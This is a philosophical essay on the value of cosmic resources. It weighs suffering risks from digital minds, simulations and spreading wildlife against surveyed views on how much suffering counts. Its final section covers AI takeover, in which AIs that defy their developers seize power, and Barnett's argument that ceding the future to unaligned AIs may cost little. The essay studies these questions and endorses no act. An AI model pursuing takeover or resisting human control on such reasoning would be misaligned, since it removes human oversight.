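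People who reject the total view have other reasons to doubt that selfish owners would create much value. If natural beauty has value that isn't good for anyone, owners will tend to neglect it. On some egalitarian views, making very well-off people even better off can make the world worse, because it increases inequality.

None of these arguments shows that self-interested uses would be worthless. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a world driven by self-interest could become vastly better than today's and still achieve only a fraction of what is possible. Suppose the owners of all 20 billion galaxies pursue their own ends with an average value-efficiency of 0.001, after subtracting any suffering they cause. On a linear view, they forgo 99.9% of the possible value but still create the same value as 20 million galaxies put to their best use.

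## Would ordinary uses of resources cause much suffering?

An average value-efficiency of 0.001 is so close to zero that a modest amount of suffering could easily make it negative, even if the owners of galaxies want only comfort, status or shrines and cause the suffering as a side effect. How much suffering they would cause is a factual question, but people who agree on the answer can still disagree about how much happiness would make up for it.

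*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on a scale vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. People who don't want anyone to suffer could still cause suffering on that scale as a side effect of pursuing something else. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls such side effects incidental suffering, and distinguishes them from suffering that someone intends and suffering that occurs in nature.

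### Side effects

Someone who wants to fill a galaxy with monuments needs workers to build them, and those workers could be digital minds, computer systems that have experiences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined an economy of uploaded human brains that work constantly, and warns that anxious or unhappy minds might be the most productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor point out that this depends on happiness also being profitable. Digital workers will suffer on a large scale only if they can feel, if distress makes them more productive or comes with the cheapest design, and if their owners don't care enough to pay for a better one.

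Processes inside a larger computation could also suffer without anyone noticing. Tomasik (2011) calls these "suffering subroutines" in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*. An advanced civilisation might run a learning algorithm on a massive scale because it is useful for many tasks, and the algorithm might resemble the pain systems in our brains closely enough to suffer. This could happen only if fairly simple processes can suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, few subroutines will suffer.

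Even an owner with good values might use suffering subroutines. Bostrom once estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives, so a year spent developing robots that feel no pain would lose about 3 × 10^21. Sotala and Gloor suggest that a classical utilitarian AI that took this estimate literally might launch whichever robots it could build soonest, even if they could suffer.

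Simulations are another possible source of suffering. Scientists might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets to learn what sorts of aliens exist, and Tomasik expects that most of the simulated animals would die painfully soon after birth. A civilisation at war might simulate battles in detail before choosing a strategy. These simulations would cause suffering only if simulated beings can feel pain and cruder simulations wouldn't be good enough. The ten-billionth simulation of evolution would probably teach scientists little that the first billion hadn't, so the number of simulations needn't grow with the number of galaxies. But an owner who ran simulated wildernesses for their beauty might always want more.

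Some people would like to spread real animals to other worlds. Whether this would increase suffering overall depends on what the lives of small animals are like, since most of them die very young. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) modelled a civilisation like ours that settles space along with its farmed and wild animals. Average welfare was positive when they weighted each animal by its number of neurons, and negative when they used the square root of that number. An animal with a ten-thousandth of a human's neurons counts for a ten-thousandth of a human under the first method and a hundredth under the second. They had little confidence in the model's other assumptions, and changing those could also reverse the result.

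Tomasik thinks biological ecosystems may matter less than computers, because making a planet habitable would probably take thousands of years, while human-level digital intelligence should arrive within a few hundred and doesn't need habitable planets. But even unlikely projects could matter if they were large enough. One critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's article points out that a one-in-a-million chance of filling a million planets with wildlife adds, in expectation, another Earth's worth of wild animals.

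Finally, owners might cause suffering through entertainment without wanting anyone to suffer. Players of computer games routinely kill thousands of characters. If future characters had feelings, a popular game could contain far more suffering minds than players. But a character that only acts hurt might entertain people just as well, so this risk depends on designers wanting characters with real feelings or being unable to tell when they have created them.

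### Cruelty and punishment

A few owners might want others to suffer. The Romans watched gladiators for entertainment, and many people today think that criminals deserve severe suffering. With advanced technology, a society could keep a prisoner alive and punish them indefinitely. Sotala and Gloor argue that if an AI gave every living human a planet or a galaxy and set no rules about what went on there, some people would almost certainly use theirs for widespread cruelty. Other owners might create suffering minds, or threaten to, to extort people who care about those minds.

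Deliberate cruelty could matter even if it were rare. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that minds designed to suffer would contain much more suffering per unit of resources than minds designed to work. If they contained a million times as much, one sadist among a million owners would cause as much suffering as all the others caused by accident.

Some people dislike suffering but accept it for the sake of another value. In Victorian London, for example, opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth worried that it might give women improper dreams. Similarly, environmentalists might want to leave animals on other planets alone even if they are suffering.

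### A larger total or a larger share

Tomasik's personal estimate is that colonising space has about a 70% chance of causing more suffering than it prevents. The estimate does not count happiness. Settlers could reduce suffering by rescuing wild animals on other planets, but nobody has found any, and most alien life may be no more sentient than bacteria. Scattering capsules of living cells around the galaxy would be easier than sending missions to improve the lives of whatever grew from them.

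Tomasik's main argument is that a spacefaring civilisation could use far more energy than life on a planet does. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, whereas a civilisation that captured all of a star's light could run enormous numbers of minds. Even if every planet already had suffering animals and the settlers rescued them all, total suffering would increase unless the civilisation produced extraordinarily little suffering per unit of energy.

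Brauner and Grosse-Holz reach a more hopeful conclusion, but they ask whether there would be more happiness than suffering. A yes to that question is compatible with a large amount of suffering, as the table below illustrates with invented figures. It starts from a published estimate, cited by Sotala and Gloor, that a single star could support 10^25 minds.

| Assumptions | Minds able to suffer | Share of those that would suffer if nobody intervened | Share of those whose owners don't intervene | Suffering minds per star |
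|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 50% | 10% | 100% | 5 × 10^23 |
| Optimistic | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 10^19 |
| Computers can't suffer | 0% | – | – | 0 |

On the optimistic assumptions, only one mind in a million suffers, but the suffering minds around one star still outnumber the people alive today by over a billion to one. So Tomasik can be right about the total even if nearly everyone in the future lives well and treats others kindly. The total stays small only if at least one of the three shares is extremely close to zero.

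Speed could increase the total further. Electronic circuits are so much faster than nerve cells that one digital mind might fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours, according to the research overview *Digital Minds*.

### Can digital systems suffer?

If computers can't suffer, ordinary uses of resources could cause much suffering only by spreading living animals, and most opportunities for cruelty on a cosmic scale would disappear too. In *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?*, Crane (2026) disputes the case for taking future AI sentience seriously. That case relies on computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough to have a mind, and Crane objects that this assumes what it is supposed to prove. Crane also distinguishes a simulation from a replica. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, and on this view a simulated animal might feel nothing.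 However, Crane's argument is about AI based on computation, and a future civilisation might build artificial minds in some other way.

Experiments haven't settled the matter. Researchers recently reported a "pain axis" inside AI models, an internal pattern from which the models supposedly sought relief. According to *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026), the experiment had significant confounds, so it is unclear whether the pattern drove the behaviour. Theories of consciousness haven't helped much either, because they were developed with human brains in mind, and applying them to a computer means deciding which features of a brain are essential to consciousness.

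The most detailed forecasts come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. They included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, and a 20% chance that someone will have created one by 2030, rising to 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

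Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study digital minds, and they warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider such minds likely or important. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about many kinds of risk. Their ratings on AI welfare and rights varied widely, and few commented on the topic. One respondent called the chance that current methods would produce conscious entities exceedingly low, but not zero. Neither survey is much evidence about what a civilisation could build in a million years, and someone can think computers could suffer in principle without thinking that today's do.

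### Does useful work require pain?

Sotala and Gloor suggest that pain might be the simplest way to guide behaviour, since it does so in a wide variety of animals. They also draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as escape, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, through which people gain skills, friends and possessions. An owner who wanted obedient workers might want the specific responses but not want the workers to gain anything of their own, so the workers could have negative emotions and hardly any positive ones.

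That bleak conclusion depends on applying a theory about human emotions to minds that someone could design from scratch, whereas evolution could only modify existing animals. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that run on "gradients of bliss", meaning that they would feel only pleasure, in varying degrees. A robot with such a mind would still pull its arm out of a fire, because doing so would feel better than leaving it there. Nobody has shown that this would work as well as pain, or that useful minds need feelings at all.

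Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider powerful agents who create sentient "tools" and are mostly indifferent to them. Designed minds needn't share animals' evolved bias towards intense pain, so we don't know whether their lives would be good or bad by default. Owners who cared even slightly would probably prefer their tools to be happy, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz think a little concern could make the tools' lives much better.

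This argument is stronger for software than for animals. A farmer who gives hens more space has to pay for the extra space for every hen. But once someone has designed a digital worker that doesn't suffer, every owner can copy the design, so even a very expensive research project would cost almost nothing per worker. Even if the design ran 0.1% slower, anyone willing to give up 1% of their output to spare the workers from suffering would still choose it.

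Brauner and Grosse-Holz also assume that indifferent owners would affect their tools' welfare in ways that are random in expectation. A reader in the forum discussion of *A longtermist critique*, an essay that disputes their conclusions, objected that indifference to chickens has systematically harmed them. Farmers confine chickens, crowd them together in conditions that spread disease, and breed them in ways that cause chronic pain.

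The objection is a good one, but chickens suffer partly because farms frustrate needs they inherited from wild ancestors. A mind made for its job needn't want anything the job denies it. This is less reassuring if developers train minds for performance without understanding what else the training creates. Nobody would then have chosen the minds' needs, and selecting for performance could make them miserable, just as selective breeding has harmed chickens.

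Caviola and Saad asked whether the total welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative ten years after the first one appeared, assuming it was based on machine learning and existed by 2040. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as roughly neutral, the 52 people who answered gave a median of 5.0 and a mean of 4.4. About 20% expected a negative total.

Optimistic respondents thought that developers might design minds to be happy, that happy minds might be more productive or easier to sell, and that digital minds could modify themselves to avoid bad experiences. Pessimistic respondents mentioned mistreatment, monotonous work, and training that relies on punishment. The median estimate was that 10% of digital welfare would occur before deployment, but some respondents thought training might involve unusually intense suffering.

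These answers are mildly encouraging about the first decade, but there could be a great deal of suffering even if total welfare is positive. The median respondent expected digital minds to match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. If each mind had about a human's capacity for welfare and 5% had terrible lives, 50 million minds would have terrible lives. The survey also excluded anything with much less capacity for welfare than a typical human, which leaves out most of the simple subroutines that worry Tomasik.

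### What factory farming predicts

Factory farming is the clearest case of people causing suffering on a huge scale to make something cheaper. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated that farmers slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, nearly ten for every person then alive. In 2018, Brauner and Grosse-Holz wrote that 93% of farmed animals lived on factory farms. They counted three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish for each living human. They judged that the average life on a factory farm was probably worse than no life at all.

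The history of farming shows that people with ordinary motives can cause enormous suffering, since hardly anyone who buys meat wants animals to suffer. People don't necessarily stop when they become richer. By 2018, meat consumption per head had been rising for more than 50 years. Better information might not change much either, because many people know how farms treat animals and eat meat anyway. Anyone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would prevent a large increase in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong.

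It is harder to infer from factory farming how much suffering a much richer civilisation would cause. People can only eat so much, so even if every human had a galaxy and nobody changed their diet, farms would use a negligible share of the resources. Factory farming is relevant to cosmic resources only as an example of how people treat powerless beings when mistreating them is convenient.

Ben West, whose argument Sotala and Gloor discuss, describes people as "not evil, just lazy". On this view, they farm animals intensively because it is the most efficient way to produce meat, and they will stop when growing meat from cells becomes cheaper, much as industrial machinery reduced the demand for slaves. But West concedes that the desire for efficiency could also produce suffering, for instance in games with sentient characters. Laziness prevents suffering only when the painless method is also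 the easier one. Owners of digital workers would have a reason to leave out feelings if these took extra computing power, but not if they came with intelligence anyway.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that factory farming will probably end or become more humane, partly because people's moral concern will widen to include animals. Why it ends will matter for predicting the more distant future. If people give up factory-farmed meat while it is still cheaper, that will be good evidence that weak moral concern can overcome convenience. But if they switch only because something else costs less, we will learn very little about how they would treat digital workers.

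### Who sets the rules?

Suppose 60% of owners would ban suffering in their own galaxies and the rest are indifferent. If each owner sets the rules for one galaxy, 60% of galaxies are protected, but if the majority sets the rules for every galaxy, all of them are. If only 40% of owners would choose a ban, separate rules protect 40% of galaxies and majority rule protects none. Even a small minority of indifferent or cruel owners can therefore cause a vast amount of suffering when nobody has authority over them, unless others can pay them to stop.

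Competition could weaken protections that nearly everyone wants. Sotala and Gloor give the example of a world in which every country halves its military spending and puts the savings into infrastructure. Almost everyone would prefer this, but no country has a reason to go first. Similarly, owners who wanted happy workers might give them up if rivals with miserable workers produced more. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that a civilisation able to survive long enough to settle space would probably be good at cooperating. That is plausible, but they are describing cooperation between powerful agents, which may not protect others. Animals, for example, have no say in the cooperation between farmers, shops and governments that supplies billions of people with meat.

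Companies may write the first rules for digital minds. The median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey expected companies to produce 65% of digital minds ten years after the first one, and governments 15%. The median respondent also expected humans to have created only 37% of these minds on purpose, although answers ranged from almost none to almost all. Respondents broadly expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds can feel, and an owner who doesn't realise that a system has feelings is unlikely to protect it.

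Developers already disagree about whether to consider the welfare of AI systems. Suleyman (2026), who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues in *A warning about 'model welfare'* that AIs don't suffer and that an AI trained to think it might be conscious and have rights could be impossible to control. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) presents a safety argument for paying attention to welfare. If AI systems have states that function like wellbeing or distress, those states will affect how the systems behave, whether or not they involve experience. Developers would then have a reason to measure and manage these states even if they cared only about safety. But that reason would lead them to remove distress only when it made a system less safe, and a system could suffer while remaining reliable.

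Digital workers may be better off than chickens in one respect, because they can ask for better treatment. Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents expected a sizeable number of digital minds to claim that they have experiences or deserve legal protection. Such claims are weak evidence, because developers can train a system to claim or deny feelings whether or not it has them. Suleyman wants developers to avoid training AIs to act as though they have feelings. This will keep people from making the serious mistake of believing that they do if AIs never have feelings, but it may make it harder for owners to notice if some eventually do.

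## How much suffering makes a use of resources bad overall?

Suppose that 95% of the digital workers in a galaxy are happy and the rest are miserable. Two people can agree on all the facts about these workers and still disagree about whether the galaxy is better than an empty one, if they weigh suffering differently.

Suppose one unit of suffering cancels w units of happiness, and suffering makes up a fraction p of all the happiness and suffering that a use of resources produces. The value of that use is then proportional to (1 - p) - wp, so the use is bad overall if p is greater than 1/(1 + w).

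| Weight of suffering (w) | Share of suffering above which a use is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

If the workers' feelings are all equally intense, the galaxy breaks even at a weight of 19. However, p measures amounts of experience, not numbers of people, so if the miserable workers' pain is ten times as intense as the others' pleasure, it makes up 10/29 of the total, or 34%, and the galaxy is bad at any weight above 1.9. The formula assumes that value adds up linearly. If goods and bads are instead aggregated separately, and the total value of goods has a ceiling while the total disvalue of bads has none, the break-even share shrinks as a civilisation grows.

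### What people say in surveys

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, studied how much weight ordinary people give to suffering. In their first experiment, 474 Americans imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some always felt something like falling in love, and the rest always felt something like being tortured. On average, participants said that 76% of the people, or about three happy people for each unhappy one, would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. Others, who judged how much of each person's life had to be happy, gave almost the same answer.

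Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so this doesn't show that people give different weights to equal amounts of suffering and happiness. A second experiment, with 356 participants, used a scale from -100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), with very mild feelings at -1 and +1. The last column below shows what participants would have answered if they had taken these numbers literally and counted all units equally.

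| People in the world | Share who must be happy (average answer) | Share needed if all units count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy and extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% |
| Mildly happy and extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% |
| Extremely happy and mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% |
| Mildly happy and mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% |

No single weight fits these answers. The second row implies that a unit of happiness cancels about 22 units of suffering, while the third implies that a unit of suffering cancels about 160 units of happiness. Participants did respond to intensity, but much less than they should have according to the scale, and many may have been thinking mainly about the number of people on each side.

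The third experiment is better evidence about moral weight. Its 278 participants accepted that the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense, and that the people concerned would consider an hour of each neutral overall. On average, they still wanted about 62% of people to be happy, a ratio of roughly 1.5 to 1. However, the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, so a large group seem to weigh happiness and suffering equally.

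The asymmetry disappeared when Caviola and colleagues asked about adding one person to a world of a million people with neutral lives. On a seven-point scale, 157 participants rated adding an extremely happy person 1.06 points above the midpoint and adding an extremely unhappy person 0.92 points below it. These distances from the midpoint didn't differ significantly. A further experiment with 369 people had a similar result, whether the world started empty or with ten billion people.

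People also demanded more happiness when asked whether they would push a button to create a population. An earlier pilot study by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, with only 14 participants, found even more extreme answers. Participants considered pressing a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and someone else similarly intense pleasure. None would press it for less than 800 minutes of pleasure. When the pleasure instead went to many people for a minute each, all but one participant said no number of people would be enough. These answers probably partly reflect reluctance to hurt someone, which people can feel even if they think the outcome would be good.

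Other answers are hard to defend on any theory. When participants considered a civilisation in which everyone was unhappy, the median ideal population was 100, not zero. They also tended to prefer a world with 1,000 people at -100 and another 1,000 at -90 to a world with only the first 1,000, apparently because the larger world had a higher average. In the forum discussion *The psychology of population ethics*, one reader doubted that philosophers should move towards popular views that seem inconsistent and implausible.

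That doubt is reasonable, and a survey of Americans recruited online can't establish the correct weight. It does show that many people weigh suffering somewhat more than happiness, and that many weigh them equally. Even a modest asymmetry can matter. According to *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, applying the surveyed asymmetry to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report makes the total for today's world negative.

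### Why suffering might count for more

*Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding, 2020) defends a much stronger asymmetry than most survey participants did. One of its arguments is that suffering is a problem for someone, while a lack of happiness needn't be. By this reasoning, an owner who leaves a galaxy empty wrongs no one, because nobody is there to miss the bliss it could have contained, but an owner who fills it with blissful minds and a few tormented ones creates victims.

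A classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, can accept that an empty galaxy has no victims and still think it worse than one full of happy beings. Survey participants who considered adding a happy person to an empty world rated this, on average, as an improvement. But if enough pleasure can outweigh any pain, as equal weights imply, it can be right to torture some beings for the enjoyment of others. Vinding presses this objection in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. Utilitarians often answer that nobody should do this in practice, or that the case is unrealistic. Vinding replies that the theory still implies such torture can be right, and that we face a similar choice whenever we could either prevent extreme suffering or create new happy beings.

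Another argument relies on sufferers' own judgement. Someone in agony may declare that nothing could make up for it, and anyone who calls the world good on balance has to overrule them. But people in ecstasy make equally extreme judgements, as Dostoevsky did about his epileptic bliss. If we distrust their judgements because the experience was overwhelming, we should also have some doubts about judgements made in agony.

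The weight of suffering could also rise with its intensity. *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering* claims that imposing extreme suffering for the sake of extreme pleasure is far worse than imposing a very unpleasant experience for the sake of a very pleasant one. On such a view, w might be 2 for a headache and 10,000 for torture, so we would have to know how intense the suffering in a galaxy was before we could apply the formula.

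Some views go further and deny that happiness has any positive value to put on the other side. Vinding cites Lukas Gloor's "tranquilism" in support of the idea that no experience is better than being wholly undisturbed. If that is right, pleasure is good only insofar as it removes or prevents some disturbance, and any suffering at all makes a galaxy worse than an empty one. The value-efficiency scale then breaks down, because the best a galaxy can do by itself is to be no worse than unused, which would have to score both 0 and 1. (Resources could still do good by relieving suffering that already exists elsewhere.)

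### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

*The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) derives a similar conclusion from two premises that many people would accept, without denying that happiness is good.

- Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- However many good lives we add to a world, adding enough lives that are not worth living along with them makes the world worse overall. This holds even if the bad lives are only just not worth living.

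The proof also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. It then takes three steps.

1. Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than some number k of slightly bad lives. Ten billion tortured lives would then be no worse than ten billion times k slightly bad ones, which contradicts the first premise. So even one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives.
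2. Take any number of wonderful lives. By the second premise, there is some number of slightly bad lives that would make the whole addition a change for the worse.
3. Replace all those slightly bad lives with one tortured life. By step 1, this makes things worse still. So no number of wonderful lives can compensate for a single tortured one.

In the break-even formula, w is infinite for suffering this severe, so the share at which a galaxy becomes bad overall is zero. One tortured mind among 20 billion galaxies of bliss would then make the whole future worse than nothing.

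An obvious objection to this view is that it seems to make extinction desirable, since someone will almost certainly have a terrible life if humanity survives. Mogensen offers two partial defences. First, the threshold might be so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever fall below it. Second, a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine what we should do, because we may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on adding up welfare. Shulman has argued that most versions of utilitarianism, including the classical one, would call for someone with unlimited power to bring about outcomes that are ruinous for nearly everyone alive today. A classical utilitarian who objects to extinction for the sake of existing people therefore has a similar problem.

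Anyone who rejects the conclusion must give up at least one of the assumptions. Giving up the claim that all populations are comparable doesn't help much, because the remaining assumptions still imply that good lives can't compensate for some fixed number of tortured ones. If that number is ten billion, and the future contains 10^28 people, as in one estimate that Mogensen cites, one tortured life in every 10^18 is enough to reach it.

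Classical utilitarians reject the first premise. They accept what philosophers call the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, that enough slightly bad lives are together worse than ten billion lives of unrelieved agony. Many people find this very hard to believe, but Mogensen suggests that problems with the alternatives may be a reason to accept it.

The other option is to give up the second premise and hold that some lives are so good that they compensate for any number of slightly bad ones. On one such theory, each life has two scores, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and one for trivial pleasures and pains, and the first takes priority. If the suffering subroutines and simulated insects that Tomasik worries about have lives that are only slightly bad, a few excellent lives could outweigh trillions of them. The theory doesn't imply the same for minds in agony, whose suffering is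 presumably not trivial.

People often support the no-compensation view with Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one neglected child. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who walk away. Mogensen thinks this is because the city wrongs the child by using it, not because the child's misery outweighs everyone else's joy. When he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that saving it would destroy the city's happiness as a side effect, he no longer feels that this happiness is too little to justify letting the child suffer. His explanation of the story seems right, but it doesn't affect the proof.

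### Are our intuitions skewed?

Defenders of equal weights argue that suffering may seem so much worse than happiness because evolution gave us pains that are more intense than our pleasures, since animals can lose far more in a moment than they can gain. If so, we are reluctant to accept torture in exchange for falling in love because we know only limited pleasures, and we might think differently if we had felt the best that a designed mind could feel.

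This explains the first survey result well, but not why the average participant still wanted 1.5 times as much happiness as suffering when both were mild and equally intense. Vinding adds that some people have experienced intense bliss and only milder pains and remain convinced of the asymmetry. Evolution may also have biased us in the other direction, by making us cling to life almost however bad it gets, and so look for reasons to think it is worth the suffering. We may know as little about the worst pains as about the best pleasures. These replies weaken the evolutionary argument, but they don't give us a reason to prefer any particular weight.

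Part of the dispute concerns facts about minds. The philosopher Travis Timmerman thinks it is largely an empirical question whether an animal's welfare can fall as far below neutral as it can rise above it, and he wouldn't be surprised if it can't. He would be somewhat more surprised if equal amounts of good and bad didn't matter equally. In the formula, the first asymmetry changes p and the second changes w.

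### Is pain cheaper to make than pleasure?

A third possible asymmetry is that a galaxy might be able to produce far more happiness than suffering, or the reverse, even if the two matter equally. Shulman's 2012 essay *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* imagines two kinds of matter: hedonium, which yields as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and dolorium, which yields as much pain as possible. By default, he expects hedonium to yield as much pleasure per joule as dolorium yields pain. An engineer who could design minds freely would not have to copy the imbalance that evolution may have left in ours.

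If someone uses a fraction of their resources for dolorium and the rest for hedonium, the result is bad overall once that fraction exceeds 1/(1 + wD/H), where w is the moral weight of suffering relative to happiness, and D and H are the amounts of suffering and happiness that a unit of resources produces. The threshold is about 9% if suffering has ten times the weight and both take equal resources to produce. It is the same if they have equal weight and suffering takes a tenth of the resources. Knutsson (2017) therefore warns against classifying utilitarians by how much hedonium they would trade for dolorium. Someone may refuse a trade because they give suffering more weight or because they think it takes fewer resources to produce, and we can't tell which from the refusal alone.

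His main objection is that nobody has said what a unit of pleasure or pain is. We couldn't say whether fear is more energy-efficient than pride without knowing what a unit of each was, and he thinks pleasure and pain may be no different. One proposal is to count the smallest differences that a mind can notice. But a machine that produced as many of these as possible might not seem to suffer especially badly, so the measure could miss what matters. Others define the units by the trades that people are willing to make, but that builds a moral weight into the units and makes it harder to say what H = D means as a claim about the world.

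*The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* offers some support for a common scale by defending "dimensionalism", the view that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of one dimension along which experiences vary. Even if dimensionalism is correct, moving equally far in each direction might take different amounts of energy.

Knutsson also points out that Shulman's comparison leaves out the resources needed to develop the hardware. If pain is easier to design, the first civilisation that can mass-produce either might be able to produce only pain. This should matter less in the long run, because owners could copy a finished design. Efficiency is also different from intensity. The most efficient way to produce a large total of pleasure might be to create vast numbers of mildly pleased minds, and the worst pain could be far more intense than the best pleasure even if H = D. That would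 matter to anyone who gives special weight to the most intense suffering.

Shulman's symmetry is a sensible starting point if we have no idea how to build either kind of matter. But it is weak evidence, and it concerns only minds optimised for pleasure or pain, whereas most owners would optimise for something else.

### Deliberate good against accidental harm

Christiano thinks that altruists with 1% of resources would create most of the future's value, which would require them to use resources much more efficiently than everyone else. By the same reasoning, the good they create could outweigh a lot of accidental suffering, because an altruist would design a whole galaxy to produce as much good as possible. If someone used miserable workers to fill a galaxy with shrines, the suffering would be a side effect, and most of the galaxy's matter may feel nothing.

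To test this, let altruists with correct values control a share s of resources and produce bliss with a value-efficiency of 1. Suppose that other owners' resources yield, per unit, a fraction e as much experience as the altruists' do, and that a share p of that experience is suffering. The value of the future is then

V = s + (1 - s) × e × (1 - p(1 + w))

The table assumes that e is a thousandth and p is 5%, as in the galaxy of digital workers.

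| Altruists' share of resources | Weight of suffering above which the future is bad |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19 |
| 0.01% | 21 |
| 0.1% | 39 |
| 1% | 221 |
| 10% | 2,241 |

With 1% of resources, altruists can make the future good even for people who give suffering a weight of 200. With 0.01%, they hardly make a difference. At a weight of 1,000, even a 1% share is far too small. V is then about -0.039, so the accidental suffering does almost five times as much harm as the altruists do good.

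These figures depend on the altruists' thousandfold advantage, which is as uncertain as the claim that the best uses are far better than ordinary ones. If the altruists' galaxies contain ten times as much experience as other owners' do, a 1% share for the altruists raises the break-even weight only from 19 to 21.

Accidental suffering might also be more intense than accidental happiness. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that competition could favour minds with disproportionately intense suffering, perhaps even the most intense possible in minds designed to be as motivated as possible. In the original example, with e at a thousandth, making the workers' suffering a hundred times as intense would cut the break-even weight for a 1% altruistic share from 221 to about 2.2.

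The argument doesn't apply to suffering that someone produces on purpose. If sadists or extortionists used 0.01% of all resources to make pain as efficiently as altruists used 1% to make bliss, the pain would cancel out the bliss if it counted 100 times as much. And if no amount of bliss can compensate for a tortured life, altruists would do better to use their resources to prevent torture, provided they could get other owners to agree.

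## What are resources worth under an unaligned AI?

An unaligned AI is an AI system with power of its own whose goals its makers did not intend and do not share. Such an AI, rather than people, could end up controlling most cosmic resources. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a takeover happens when AIs that egregiously defy their developers' intentions seize effectively all power, without buying it from humans in deals that they largely honour. According to the essay, such a takeover would probably lead to much worse uses of cosmic resources, even if it spared most people.

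How much worse an unaligned AI's use of resources would be than humans' use depends on whether the AI, or any minds it creates, would be conscious, whether their lives would go well, and whether the AI would deliberately create anything valuable. It also depends on what humans would have done instead. If an AI achieves 1% of a galaxy's potential value, 99% is lost compared with a human owner who would have achieved all of it, but nothing is lost compared with one who would also have achieved 1%.

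### Why the loss might be small

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, calls the preference for human values over AI values largely arbitrary from an impartial moral perspective. He strongly disagrees with many humans but still respects their autonomy and legal rights. He would give AIs some control of the future for the same reasons he would give it to human children whose values differ from his.

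In 2024, Barnett considered what three moral outlooks imply about unaligned AI. He thinks aligning AI systems, meaning making them share human preferences, is clearly valuable if we are committed to preserving the human species or concerned for people alive today or in the near future. Under total utilitarianism, he thinks the value of alignment is unclear and plausibly close to zero.

Total utilitarians don't care who feels a pleasure or whose preferences are satisfied, and changing what an AI wants doesn't by itself make its life better. An AI that replaced humanity would also build a civilisation, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave none. So on this view alignment helps only if it leads to more conscious beings or better lives.

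Resources might be worth little under unaligned AIs if those AIs felt nothing. Barnett replies that an AI with an arbitrary goal could still be conscious. People get satisfaction from luxury watches, and a civilisation of paperclip makers could get it from paperclips. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, and most theories explain it by kinds of information processing that machines could also do. Aligned and unaligned systems would also go through similar training, so if one kind is conscious, the other probably is too.

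People who expect an AI's future to be worthless often picture a mind that is little more than a powerful ability to achieve goals, with joy, curiosity and friendship as optional. If they are right, octopuses are poor evidence about AI consciousness, because evolution may have produced consciousness for reasons unrelated to pursuing goals efficiently. This objection doesn't affect the argument from similar training, but that argument covers only the first AIs. Humans who stayed in control could later choose to build minds that they had good reason to think were conscious, while an AI that felt nothing might never see a reason to.

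Barnett's argument can still hold if we are somewhat uncertain whether AIs would be conscious. Suppose there is a 70% chance that they would be. If conscious AIs would create 1.5 times as much value as humans, an AI future would still be slightly better in expectation than a human one, since 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05.

Alignment might also help because some humans want to fill the universe with happy beings, and an AI with human preferences would presumably give some weight to that one. Barnett finds this argument more plausible but still weak. Few people are total utilitarians, and birth rates are falling around the world. Apart from having children, people mostly create conscious beings to use them, as farmers do with animals. Most people also like wilderness, so an aligned AI might preserve land that an unaligned one would cover with data centres full of conscious minds.

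Barnett expects humans in control to spend most of their resources on their own consumption. Whether the AIs working for them were conscious would then depend mainly on which designs were cheapest, and the cheapest designs would probably be much the same whoever was in charge. A few billion very rich humans might have less total welfare than a far larger population of poorer AIs.

### Value that someone is trying to create

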